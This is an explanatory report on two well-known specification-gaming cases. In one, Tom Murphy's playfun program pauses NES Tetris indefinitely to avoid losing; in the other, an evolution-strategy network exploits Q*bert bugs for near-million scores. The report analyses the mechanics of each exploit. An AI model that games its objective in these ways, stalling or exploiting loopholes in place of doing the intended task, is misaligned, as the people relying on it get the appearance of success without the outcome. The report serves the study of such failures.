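# Video game exploits found by lookahead during play and by training beforehand

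## What did the two programs do, and where is the search in each?

Programs that play video games sometimes reach high scores in ways their developers didn't have in mind. Two cases from old console games come up often in writing about artificial intelligence. One was found by a search that ran during play, and the other by a search that finished before play began.

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a home console of the 1980s. He described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings and Time Travel*, published in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013*. SIGBOVIK is a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University, but Murphy stated near the top of his paper that the work was real. His program did well at Super Mario Bros. and terribly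 at Tetris, where the player has to pack falling pieces into complete rows. It never completed a row. When the pile had almost reached the top and the next piece was going to end the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

Five years later, three researchers at the University of Freiburg trained neural networks to play Atari games. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes how one network played Q*bert, a game about a creature that hops around a pyramid of platforms. The network finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The game failed to advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million points before the time limit. The two other networks trained in the same way averaged about 17,000 and 5,000 points. The researchers could not explain the blinking, and the same network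 scored low in 22 of 30 test games. In the paper's IJCAI 2018 version, they called the bug previously unknown and pointed to a reproduction on an original Atari console, so the fault lies in the game itself.

### Emulators and exact replay

Both programs played on an emulator, software that imitates a game console exactly enough to run its original games. As Murphy explained for the NES, an array of 2,048 bytes stands in for the console's memory, the emulator runs the game's code as the console's processor would, and a keyboard or another program supplies the button presses. The controller has eight buttons, so one byte records which are pressed. The game can read that byte only once per video frame, about 60 times a second, so a complete record of someone's play is a sequence of about 60 bytes per second.

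Emulation of this kind is deterministic, so a game started from the same condition and given the same string of inputs produces the same frames every time. This is true even of games that seem to involve chance. NES Tetris picks its pieces with a pseudo-random number generator, whose results look random but follow entirely from numbers already in the machine. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, the choice depends on the generator, how many pieces the game has picked since its last reset, and which piece came before. Restoring all of those numbers and pressing the same buttons therefore produces the same pieces.

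A save state is a stored copy of the emulator's whole condition: the 2,048 bytes of memory, the processor's registers, the state of the graphics chip and the emulator's own bookkeeping. In Murphy's emulator, this took less than 14 kilobytes. Loading a save state returns the game to exactly that instant, any number of times. A program can press a button, watch the next ten seconds, then go back and press a different one, which is the "time travel" of Murphy's title. Each trial is called a rollout. In a deterministic game, a rollout shows exactly what will happen if the program later presses the same buttons from the same point.

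A fixed network playing a deterministic Atari game from the same start would play it the same way every time. To make the 30 test games differ, the Freiburg group began each one with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, before the network took over.

### Objectives, policies and exploits

An objective is the quantity that a search or a training process is designed to raise. For the Atari networks, this was the game score. Murphy wanted a method that would work on many NES games without knowledge of their rules, so his program computed its objective from the console's memory. It used a short recording of Murphy playing to find combinations of bytes that tended to go up as he played, then treated further rises as progress. Both quantities usually rise when someone plays well, but neither is the same as playing well.

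A policy is a rule that maps what is on the screen to an action. The Freiburg policy is a neural network, essentially a long formula with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the four latest screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produces one number for each possible joystick action. The player takes the action with the highest number, and a few frames later the same calculation runs again on newer images. Murphy's program has no such rule. It ignores the Tetris screen and works only from memory and rollouts.

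In this report, an exploit is a way of scoring well under the stated objective that its designers did not intend. It may or may not involve a programming bug. The blinking platforms are a bug, but pausing Tetris forever to avoid playing uses an ordinary feature in a way nobody intended.

What counts as "intended" in that definition is less clear than it looks. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Specification gaming* that researchers who use Atari games to test a training method want to know whether the method can raise a score. For that purpose, a loophole is as good as honest play, and finding one is even a good sign. The Freiburg group counted the discovery of bugs among their paper's contributions. The same behaviour becomes a problem when someone wants the task itself done. Whether the million points were a success or a failure therefore depends on what the experimenters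 wanted. The behaviour can still be called an exploit in either case, since no one who chose the game score as an objective had blinking platforms in mind.

### The same search in two places

In both cases, search means generating several candidates, evaluating each against an objective and keeping the best. This can happen during play or in training beforehand, as a very small game can show.

The game has two buttons, A and B, and lasts three presses. Each press of A earns one point and B earns nothing, so the designer expected a good player to press A three times. But the designer also made a programming error, and the sequence B, A, B pays nine points. These are all the possible games:

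| Presses | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A lookahead player uses an emulator and a save state to play this game. It tries AAA and gets 3 points, reloads the save state, tries AAB and gets 2, and so on through all eight sequences. Then it reloads once more and plays the highest-scoring sequence, BAB, as its final choice. This is runtime lookahead, a search over possible future moves carried out during play.

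The trained player is a lookup table and has no emulator. The table has one row for each situation in which the player might have to press a button: the start of the game, the two situations after one press, and the four after two presses. Each of the seven rows holds one button, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible tables. Before the real game, a training program plays one game with each table and keeps one with the highest score. (A game uses only three of the seven rows and the other four can hold anything, so 2⁴ = 16 tables press B, A, B and tie for first place.) In the real game, the table supplies B, then A, then B. The training program searched over players instead of moves, and it finished before the real game began. When the player is a neural network, training searches over settings of its parameters.

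Both players press the same buttons, find the designer's mistake and score nine. The lookahead player runs eight rollouts when it plays, while the trained player runs none. The trained player's table contains no record of the 127 tables rejected during training and no estimate of what another button would have earned.

The real programs had far too many candidates to try them all. Eight buttons give 256 combinations per frame, so one second of NES play allows roughly 10¹⁴⁴ different sequences. Murphy's program kept 40 candidate futures at a time, committed to ten frames of play and then compared again. Its horizon, or how far ahead it looked, was at most 800 frames, about 13 seconds. The Freiburg group could not try every setting of 1.7 million parameters either. They used evolution strategies, a training method that adds random noise to a network's parameters, scores the variants and moves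 towards the best ones. Both methods favoured the best of the candidates they happened to try.

The toy players match the real ones closely but not perfectly. Before play, Murphy's program derived its objective and a stock of short button patterns from his recording. That preparation determined what would count as progress, but the program still chose during play which buttons to press as the Tetris pile neared the top. It also ran much slower than real time, needing about an hour of computing for every 16 seconds of game.

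The Atari player compares alternatives in the sense that it picks the highest of several outputs, but it gets those numbers from one pass through the formula, without trying any of the actions in the emulator to see what happens. It is harder to say whether some calculation inside the network amounts to looking ahead, and we can't tell from the player's outer workings alone.

### How the two cases came to share a list

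Writers on AI usually classify both stories as specification gaming, which AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They include the exploitation of simulator bugs because they see the designer's false assumption about how the simulated world works as the deeper fault. Krakovna started a public list of examples in 2018 with 30 entries, and it had about 60 by 2020. The gaming site Kotaku also told the Tetris and Atari stories back to back, linking them with the words "Another AI".

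The entry "Tetris pass" in a copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, says "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing". (Playfun was Murphy's name for the part of his software that plays.) Murphy's program had no stored habit of pausing Tetris games and arrived at the pause during the game it was losing. The entry "Qbert - million" quotes the Freiburg paper, beginning with "The agent discovers an in-game bug". "Discovers" is a little misleading, because if anything discovered the bug, it was the training run. The network in the accompanying video had the behaviour in its parameters before that game started.

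The list has columns for the title, description, video or image, authors, original source and the person who passed the example on, but none for where the search took place. Readers can work this out from some descriptions, such as one about planners that exploit errors in a learned model of their surroundings, but not from many others. In one entry, a reimplementation of AlphaGo, the Go program, "learns to pass forever" if the rules allow it. AlphaGo combines trained networks with lookahead during play, and it isn't clear from the entry which was responsible. Labels for the type of system, which some other lists include, would not help much, because a system that learned by trial and error may or may not also look ahead.

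Definitions of specification gaming do not distinguish the two programs by where the search happens. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Both programs' exploits meet this definition. The paper also separates exploits that a model learns during training from exploits that it carries out in deployment, after training. Because this distinction depends on when the exploit happens, the Atari network's use of its bug in test games after training counts as deployment, as does the Tetris pause, even though the Atari network was running on finished parameters and the Tetris program was still trying out possible futures.

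A narrower definition would separate the two exploits, though for a different reason. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread on the AI Alignment Forum, Byrnes proposed reserving the term for undesired ways of getting a high reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Murphy's program had no such reward, so its pause would not count. The near-million points arguably would, because the game score served as the reward when the researchers trained their network on Q*bert.

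In the toy game, the player pressed the same buttons whether the search took place during play or in training beforehand. But that game has only eight sequences, one starting position and a fixed scoring rule. In real games, or when the scoring rule or starting position changes, the two kinds of player may behave differently. If they do, a list that leaves out where the search took place could omit something important.

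## Why did Murphy's player pause Tetris and leave it paused?

The player most likely paused because waiting scored better than continuing a lost game. That score combined the points on the Tetris screen with other measures of progress, some of which rose simply because time passed.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes learnfun, a program that derives the objective and the button patterns from a recording, and playfun, which uses them to play. Murphy tuned the system on Super Mario Bros., then recorded himself briefly playing several other games, including Tetris, and ran the system on each with the same settings. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the summary of a later talk, he said it worked on dozens of games without modification, but called some of the results hilariously bad.

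### Finding bytes that go up

Learnfun searches copies of the console's memory, one for each frame of the recording, for numbers that rise. Murphy assumed, as a simplification, that winning always means some value goes up, such as the score, the level number or the character's position. He didn't tell the program which byte held which value.

A single byte is often a poor measure of progress. In Super Mario Bros., World 2-1 follows World 1-4, so the level number drops from 4 to 1 just as the player moves ahead. Comparing the worlds first, and the levels only if the worlds are the same, solves this problem. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Murphy's version uses an ordered list of memory addresses, L₁ to Lₖ. It compares two copies of the memory, A and B, at the first address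 on the list where they differ. If A has the smaller number there, A comes before B. If they match at every address on the list, they count as equal, whatever the rest of the memory contains.

The same method works for numbers too big for one byte. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, a wiki page on how the game uses its memory, shows the score stored in three bytes with the lowest digits first. A list of those addresses in reverse order puts the highest digits first, so it ranks any two scores correctly.

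Learnfun builds each list one address at a time. Suppose the recording had only four frames and the memory only three bytes:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Level | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Lives | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

At the start, a byte qualifies if it never falls from one frame to the next and rises at least once. Only the world number qualifies, because the level number and the number of lives both fall between frames 2 and 3. Once the world number is first in the list, those falls no longer matter, because the world number already places frame 3 after frame 2. The remaining bytes are then compared only on the steps from frame 1 to frame 2 and from frame 3 to frame 4. The level number rises on both, so it goes second. The number of lives rises on neither, so it is left out. The finished list is ⟨world, level⟩, and losing a life doesn't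 affect the order it gives.

With 2,048 bytes, several addresses may qualify at each step. Learnfun picks one at random, so repeated runs can produce different lists. One list, made from 4,000 frames of Super Mario Bros., had 43 addresses, and Murphy was unimpressed by it. Its value stayed flat for long stretches, then climbed smoothly between levels, when the controller had no effect. He thought the bytes behind those climbs were probably timers that counted up every frame.

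To get a more useful mix, learnfun makes 50 lists from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart. Widely spaced frames skip over brief setbacks, such as Mario walking left to get around an obstacle.

Learnfun then gives each list a weight. It ranks the different values that the list takes during the recording from lowest to highest, subtracts the rank at the first frame from the rank at the last, and divides by the number of different values. Negative results become zero. A list with five different values that starts on the lowest and ends on the highest has a weight of 0.8. A timer that takes thousands of values and never falls has a weight close to 1. The weights therefore favour whatever rises from the start of the recording to the end, and a clock does that at least as well as a player's score.

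An early version got the weights wrong and gave credit to lists that started high, even if they only fell afterwards. Murphy noticed the mistake while writing the paper and called the effect of fixing it a huge breakthrough. He fixed it before running the games he reports on, so it doesn't explain the Tetris result.

### Choosing ten frames at a time

Learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into pieces of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, which Murphy calls motifs. Playfun is more likely to pick motifs that occur more often in the recording. Murphy added motifs after a simpler search failed. That search tried all 256 button combinations on each frame and kept whichever raised the objective most. At best, Mario twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely affects a player's progress by the next frame.

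With motifs, Mario moved, but he still ran into enemies. By the time a collision shows up in memory, it's too late to jump. Playfun therefore judges a move by what could follow it. It keeps 40 futures, which are strings of motifs with target lengths between 50 and 800 frames, and repeats these steps:

1. Save the state of the game.
2. Cut the first ten frames off each future. These are the candidates for the next move. If some of them are identical, add random motifs to bring the number back to 40.
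3. Load the saved state and play one candidate. From the point it reaches, play out the rest of all 40 futures in turn, going back to that point each time, and compare the memory at the end of each with the memory at the start. Do the same for every other candidate.
4. Give each candidate a score based on the futures in which the objective rose.
5. Play the ten frames of the best candidate for good and add them to the output.
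6. Drop the five futures that did worst across all the candidates, and replace another seven with altered copies of the best one. Extend every future to its full length with more motifs, and return to step 1.

The scores in step 4 are deliberately optimistic. Playfun will also choose the later moves, so a bad future does no harm as long as a good one is available. A good future also stays in the pool after playfun has used its first ten frames. Since the game is deterministic, playfun can follow a promising sequence to its end without finding it again by chance.

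Playfun also adjusts the motifs' weights as it plays, raising those that seem to bring progress and lowering the others. During development, the weight of the motif for pressing nothing sometimes grew so large that all the futures consisted of waiting. Murphy thought this happened because waiting usually improves some of the objectives, since the game contains frame counters and a byte that tracks its position in the music. He limited the weights and had playfun ignore them for a few of the futures.

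From time to time, playfun goes back several hundred frames and looks for a better way to play the stretch since then. It keeps only replacements that score better on the objective. In Tetris, this could have undone a badly placed piece only if the alternative made some list rise further, not just if it left a tidier stack.

### What each decision costs

Trying 40 candidates against 40 futures takes 1,600 rollouts. If the lengths of the futures are spread evenly between 50 and 800 frames, the average is 425, and the rollouts total 680,000 frames. Murphy's emulator took about 500 microseconds per frame, so choosing the next ten frames, a sixth of a second of play, needs about 340 seconds of processor time.

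A thousand frames of play need 100 such choices, which take 34,000 processor-seconds. Divided among the twelve processes Murphy ran at once, that is about 47 minutes, while he reported about an hour. The estimate leaves out backtracking and coordinating the processes, which add time, and a cache of frames already emulated, which saves some. The twelve processes also shared six processor cores.

The program plays more than 200 times slower than the console. Between choices, the game is held in a save state while the program runs its rollouts. The output is a movie file, a list of button presses that the emulator can replay at normal speed. Anyone who has watched the Tetris pause has watched such a replay, so it is debatable whether the movie or the program counts as the player.

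### How the Tetris game was lost

In Tetris, playfun kept entering the menu and going back to the title screen, and it took several seconds to start a game. Murphy concluded that the Start button was among the motifs. The first fifth of his recording consisted of menus, where a player has to press Start, and learnfun treats those presses like any others. During play, Start pauses the game. Murphy didn't like the idea of banning the button. However, Antithesis, a software-testing company that later searched the same game from save states, used Start only to get past the start screen in an early version.

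Murphy thought playfun placed the pieces worse than a random player would have. He suggested that placing a piece earns a few points, which probably counted as progress, so playfun had an incentive to stack pieces quickly but not to pack them well.

The game's code partly supports this. According to *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a player gets these points only by holding Down until the piece locks into place. A piece that falls by itself earns nothing unless it completes a row. At level 0, a piece takes 48 frames to fall one row, so falling the full height of an empty board without Down takes more than 900 frames, which is longer than playfun's longest future. With Down held, the piece falls one row every two frames and reaches the bottom in about 40. Murphy doesn't give the starting level, but if it was 0, a piece could have landed on an almost empty board only in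 futures with plenty of Down presses.

Completing rows earns far more points than dropping pieces. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, one row earns 40 points at level 0 and four at once earn 1,200, while dropping a piece the full height of the board earns 19 at most. But the simplest scoring rule in Murphy's paper adds up the weights of the lists that rose and ignores how far they rose. Under that rule, going from 100 points to 101 is as good as going from 100 to 1,300. Completing a row would also raise the game's count of finished rows, but playfun could credit this only if learnfun had found that count in the recording and one of the futures happened to complete a row.

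The score may also have mattered less than Murphy thought. He saw some of the objectives jump when he believed pieces were landing, and took this to mean that they included the score. But Data Crystal lists other bytes that would jump at about the same moments. One counts the pieces since the console was switched on, and others count how many of each shape the game has dealt. These counts go up with every new piece, however badly the player placed the last one. An objective built on them would reward fast stacking even if it didn't include the score.

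The stack grew, whichever bytes were responsible. Murphy noticed a tiny bit of sensible play as it neared the top, probably because some of the futures now reached the end of the game. A rough calculation supports this. A game of NES Tetris ends when a new piece appears on top of filled squares and locks there without moving. At level 0, a piece with three rows left to fall needs about 190 frames to fall and lock, and a blocked piece after it would lock 48 frames later, so the game would end in about 240 frames, or four seconds. If the lengths of the futures are spread evenly, three quarters of them are longer than that. The game would end sooner at a higher starting level.

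Then, just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun pressed Start.

### Why waiting could win

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the comparison could have gone. Suppose learnfun had found only two lists, a timer with a weight of 1 and the score with a weight of 0.8. Add a list's weight if it rises during a rollout and subtract it if it falls, which is also how Murphy's backtracking compares two states. Suppose as well that after a lost game, the rollout runs on long enough for the score to go back to zero. There are then three possible results:

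| What happens in the rollout | Timer | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game stays paused | +1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A piece lands with points, and the game goes on | +1 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| The game ends, and the score returns to zero | +1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Playfun has four futures in this example, none of which contains Start. Its two candidates for the next ten frames are pressing Start to pause and playing on. Playfun scores each candidate by adding up its totals over the four futures, leaving out any below zero.

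While the stack is low, none of the four futures reaches the end of the game. If a piece lands and earns points in each one, playing on scores 4 × 1.8 = 7.2. Pausing scores 4 × 1.0 = 4.0, so playfun plays on. When the stack is near the top, three of the futures reach the end of the game, and only the shortest stops before it. Playing on then scores 3 × 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.4. Pausing still scores 4.0, so playfun presses Start to pause.

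Ten frames later, playfun has to choose again between pressing Start to resume and pressing nothing to stay paused. The board has not changed, so resuming scores 2.4, staying paused scores 4.0, and playfun presses nothing. It doesn't need a plan to stay paused forever, because it chooses again every ten frames, or 360 times for each minute of paused play, and makes the same choice each time.

The timer alone would not make the player stay paused, because it rises by the same amount whether the game is paused or not. Playing on has to be worse in some other way, and in the example this is the loss of the score. But the timer is also needed, because without it playing on would score higher than pausing. The paused futures would all score zero. The three losing futures would score below zero and drop out of the sum, and the short future would still score 0.8 for landing its piece.

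The real run had 40 futures and many more lists, and some futures would have contained Start. A future that pauses the game later makes it safe to play for another ten frames. This may be why the player didn't pause until it had almost no time left to do so.

### What Murphy saw and what he guessed

In his paper, Murphy reports the pause but not the scores that playfun gave its candidates at that moment, so the comparison in the example is a reconstruction.

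Murphy wrote that there "appear to be some frame counters" among the objectives that learnfun found for Tetris, and that they rose smoothly throughout the recording. He also wrote that paused states in Bubble Bobble, another game he tried, probably look like modest progress because bytes such as the music position keep advancing. It's a reasonable guess that something in Tetris keeps counting during a pause as well, although he doesn't identify the byte.

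He also doesn't say what made losing look worse than waiting. The best evidence comes from other games, where the same program often treated death as harmless. At the start of World 1-3 in Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into a pit. Murphy thought playfun rated this the best future because dying set Mario back only one screen and the number of lives wasn't part of the objective. In Bubble Bobble, the player's dinosaur, Bub, wasted its early lives, and Murphy suggested that dying looked like a fast way to get to the corner of the screen where it reappears. On Bub's last life, playfun played carefully. So playfun avoided losing only when it would lower enough of the bytes on its lists, as the end of a Tetris game presumably did.

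Playfun had only lists of bytes and a few seconds of simulated play, with no representation of winning or losing. Murphy's joke about the pause, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play", wrongly suggests that the program understood the game was lost.

The length of the pause is also uncertain, because Murphy gives no figure for Tetris. Playfun runs until someone stops it, so the claim that the game would have stayed paused indefinitely goes beyond what he observed. The example suggests that it would have stayed paused unless one of the new futures included a way to avoid losing.

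### The pause that ended

Playfun also paused Bubble Bobble, but unlike in Tetris, it found a future in which it could escape. In this game, Bub traps monsters in bubbles and bursts them. Playfun could pause because starting a game takes two presses of Start, and the second ended up among the motifs. When Bub was on its last life and in trouble, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

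Playfun keeps searching while the game is paused. In each round, it cuts the first ten frames off every future. A future that begins with a fatal jump and continues with a good attack becomes useful once the jump has been cut off. Playfun also replaces twelve futures per round, dropping five and overwriting seven with altered copies of the best one. The pause lasted a thousand frames, or a hundred rounds, so playfun made about 1,200 replacements while the monsters stood still. That was 17 seconds of the movie, but at Murphy's reported speed it gave the program about an extra hour of computing on the same position.

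Nobody designed pausing as a way to stall. Murphy thought it suggested that playfun lacked a feature, and he proposed letting the program skip a turn when all its futures were bad, which would have the same effect without the Start button.

The Tetris pause gave playfun the same opportunity. A comment in *Wireheading :)*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Murphy's work, explains the difference by saying that Bub could still escape while the Tetris player was trapped. That is plausible, because NES Tetris chooses the next piece in advance and keeps it in memory, so waiting could not have brought a better one. But Murphy did not show that the position was hopeless. A piece that appears on top of filled squares can sometimes still move off them, so there may have been an escape that none of the futures included.

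Another commenter in the thread argued that playfun would still have left the game paused even if it had searched deeply enough to complete rows. This is probably right about lost positions, because if every way of playing on loses within the search horizon and waiting scores better than losing, a deeper search would also choose to pause. But a deeper search would get into such positions less often, and it might find an escape that playfun missed.

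### Stomping an enemy from below

Playfun also found a real programming bug, in Super Mario Bros. Mario normally defeats a Goomba, a small walking enemy, by landing on its head. Murphy describes a scene in which Mario bounced off one Goomba and flew up towards the feet of another. He was too slow to reach the platform above and was about to hit the second Goomba from underneath, which should have killed him. But the game counts any contact as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even when the enemy is above him. Mario had just passed the top of his jump and started to fall when they touched, so the Goomba died and the extra bounce carried him up to the platform.

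The learned objective includes nothing about Goombas or the direction in which Mario is moving. Playfun only needed to try a future that contained the right button presses. The rollout showed Mario alive and on the platform, and the same presses were certain to work again in the game. A human player who knew about the bug would still have to reach the top of the jump at just the right moment, whereas Playfun could reject futures with the wrong timing before any of them became part of the movie.

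Unlike the Tetris pause, this exploit helped Playfun get further in the game, as Murphy wanted, and he called the program's use of bugs a delight. Playfun could not distinguish between the two cases.

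## How did training find the scoring bug in Q*bert?

Training probably found the bug by chance. One randomly altered network happened to finish the first level in a way that triggered the bug, and the training method then favoured the alterations that set that network apart. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were testing whether a very simple method from the 1970s could match a more elaborate one that OpenAI had used on Atari games in 2017, and were not looking for bugs.

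### One round of training

The simple method is the canonical evolution strategy. It keeps one current network, whose 1.7 million parameters form a long list of numbers, θ. These start as random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Make 798 variants of the current network. For each one, draw a list ε of 1.7 million random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiply the list by a small step size, σ, and add it to θ.
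2. Let each variant play one game, and record its score.
3. Rank the variants by score and keep the noise lists of the best 50, the "parents".
4. Add a weighted average of those 50 lists, again multiplied by σ, to θ. The result is the current network for the next round. Discard all 798 variants.

*An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a follow-up by Fuks, Awad and colleagues from the same university, gives the step size as 0.01. The noise was therefore about a fifth as large as the starting parameters. A change that small might not alter any of a network's actions. To make the output more sensitive to such changes, the group rescaled the signals inside the network, using 128 screens saved from random play as a reference.

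With μ parents, numbered from best to worst, step 4 is

θ_new = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_μ ε_μ)

and the weight of the parent in place i is

wᵢ = (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln i) / S,

where S is the sum of ln(μ + 0.5) − ln j over all places j from 1 to μ, so the weights add up to 1. For three parents, ln 3.5 is about 1.253, and the weights are:

| Place | ln 3.5 − ln(place) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.253 | 0.64 |
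| 2 | 0.560 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1.967 | 1.00 |

Suppose one parameter is 0.3000, and the three parents' noise values for it are +1.2, −0.5 and +0.4. The weighted average is 0.64 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.66. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives 0.0066, which raises the parameter to 0.3066. The same calculation updates the other 1.7 million parameters.

With 50 parents, the best variant has a weight of 8.2 percent, the tenth 3.4 percent and the last 0.02 percent. These weights depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. The next current network is a weighted blend of all 50 variants rather than the winning one. Because this blend has not played a game yet, the group set aside one processor to test it.

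### The experiment

The group trained networks on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each game had three separate training runs, and each run used 400 processors for ten hours. In each round, one processor tested the current network and the other 399 played two games each, for a total of 798. The paper labels these runs "5 hours" because 800 processors would have taken about that long. A run had time for up to a few thousand rounds, and a thousand rounds is about 800,000 games.

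Like the test games, each training game began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. It ended only when the player lost the last life or after 25,000 decisions. Since the network chose an action every four frames, the limit was 100,000 frames, or nearly 28 minutes of play. The objective was the total score, without the "clipping" that some researchers use to reduce every reward to the same small size.

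After training, each network played 30 test games. These are the Q*bert results, as means and standard deviations, with OpenAI's method as reimplemented by the Freiburg group for comparison:

| | Simple method, "1 hour" | Simple method, "5 hours" | OpenAI's method, "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle run | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
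| Worst run | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The rows rank the runs within each column, so the best run at one hour may not be the best at five. None of the one-hour networks had a score that suggests the big bug, so the successful run must have found it, or at least become able to repeat it, after the first hour.

Across all eight games, the simple method did significantly better than OpenAI's in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7. It was competitive, which was the point of the experiment, but in some games, such as Seaquest and Enduro, most runs settled on mediocre play.

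### Luring the enemy off the pyramid

Training produced two exploits in Q*bert. Both involve the first level, where the player has to hop on every cube in a pyramid to change its colour while a snake called Coily chases them.

In the first exploit, the player leaves the level unfinished and waits for Coily to come close. It then jumps off the pyramid, and Coily jumps after it. The game awards points for getting rid of Coily but doesn't take away a life, so the player can repeat this until the time limit. The group's February 2018 preprint said that the player lost a life and then earned enough points for a new one. The published version corrected this, but the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* had already repeated the preprint's account.

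Players knew about this bug, or a very similar one. The Atari Compendium, a catalogue of quirks in Atari games, describes jumping off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind. A player who repeats this can take the score past 100,000, where the counter resets to zero, without leaving the first pyramid. The site lists the network's version separately because its jump goes to the left, from a different cube.

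In the arcade version, luring Coily off the pyramid earns 500 points and changing a cube to its final colour earns 25, according to Pixelated Arcade. If the Atari version uses the same values, one fall earns as much as 20 cubes. With clipped rewards, it would have counted the same as one cube. Leaving rewards unclipped therefore probably encouraged the exploit. The Freiburg group noticed a similar effect in Space Invaders, where the best network hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared.

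### The level that would not end

The player triggers the second exploit, the one with the blinking platforms, by completing the first level with a particular sequence of moves.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes to which Chrabaszcz and Hutter contributed, adds that the game's score counter rolls over after 99,999 and did so many times before the time limit. It gives the best earlier score by a program as about 24,000.

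The bug earned nearly a million points in 100,000 frames, or about ten points per frame, so the total depends mostly on how long the game is allowed to last. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) criticize Atari scores in general on these grounds, because once a player stops dying, its score mainly measures the time allowed. Some researchers stop games after five minutes, and at that limit the same bug would earn less than 180,000 points. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2,400,000 for Q*bert, so some news reports were wrong to call the exploit's score an all-time record. People set such records over several hours of play.

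### Eight successes in thirty

The best run's average of 263,242 is misleading, because its games came in two very different kinds. The 22 low-scoring test games leave eight at close to a million, and these numbers are enough to reproduce the published result. Suppose that each of the eight successes scored 980,000 and each of the 22 failures scored 2,500:

- The mean is (8 × 980,000 + 22 × 2,500) / 30 ≈ 263,200.
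- The standard deviation is (980,000 − 2,500) × √(8/30 × 22/30) ≈ 432,300.

Both are within 0.2 percent of the figures in the paper. Other numbers of successes fit badly. With seven, each success would have to score about 1.05 million points to match the mean and the spread, and each failure about 24,000, which would not be a low score. With nine, the failures would need negative scores. The instructions for the published code, in liorfuks's *meta_pop*, also give eight successes in 30 and advise users to rerun the network until the bug appears.

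Eight successes in 30 games is only a rough estimate of how often the network triggers the bug, because games that start with the same number of idle moves are identical. If the number of idle moves was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30, then 30 test games would include only about 19 different ones on average, so some of the eight successes may be repeats. Still, the failures suggest that the network had no dependable way of triggering the bug.

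### How one game could steer the search

Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q*bert* quotes the researchers' explanation to The Register. They thought the network first had to become good enough, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. They suspected that one variant then ran into the bug and scored far more than the others, so it had the highest weight in the next update. This "slowly moved the solution" towards networks whose variants hit the bug more often.

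This would have been slow at first, because a variant that scored a million points had a weight of only 8.2 percent, the same as if it had won by a single point. If the weights had been proportional to the scores, a variant with a million points among 49 other parents with 10,000 each would have had a weight of 67 percent. Under the actual rule, the update added only 8.2 percent of the noise that had produced the lucky game, and most of those 1.7 million random numbers presumably had nothing to do with the bug.

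The effect grows as hits become more common. If ten variants hit the bug in the same round, they take the first ten places and get 51 percent of the weight. If fifty hit it, they get all the weight, and the variants that miss have no influence on the update. Averaging also helps because random changes that make the bug more likely tend to appear in many of the winning variants and add up, while irrelevant changes differ from one variant to the next and mostly cancel out.

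The size of the score still mattered because a variant's rank was partly luck. Each variant played only one game per round, from a random start, so a slightly better variant could easily finish behind a worse one that had a good game. But no variant could beat a million points through ordinary play, however lucky it was, so any variant that hit the bug was sure of a place near the top.

The same rule also made it hard to get rid of the failures. A variant that hits the bug from a quarter of the possible starts looks perfectly reliable if its one game begins from one of them. If variants late in training succeeded as often as the final network did, about 213 of the 798 would hit the bug in each round, and all 50 parents would come from this group. More reliable variants would be more likely to get into the group, but their rank within it would depend only on how many points they collected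 in that game.

Three features of the experiment could have helped the first hit to happen or to count:

- **Games continued after a death.** On the AtariAge forum, in a thread started by LS650 (2018), one user noticed that the player in the video lost three lives in quick succession by jumping off the bottom row, then finished the level on its last life. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, some well-known methods end each training game at the first death. That would have cut this game short before the bug appeared.
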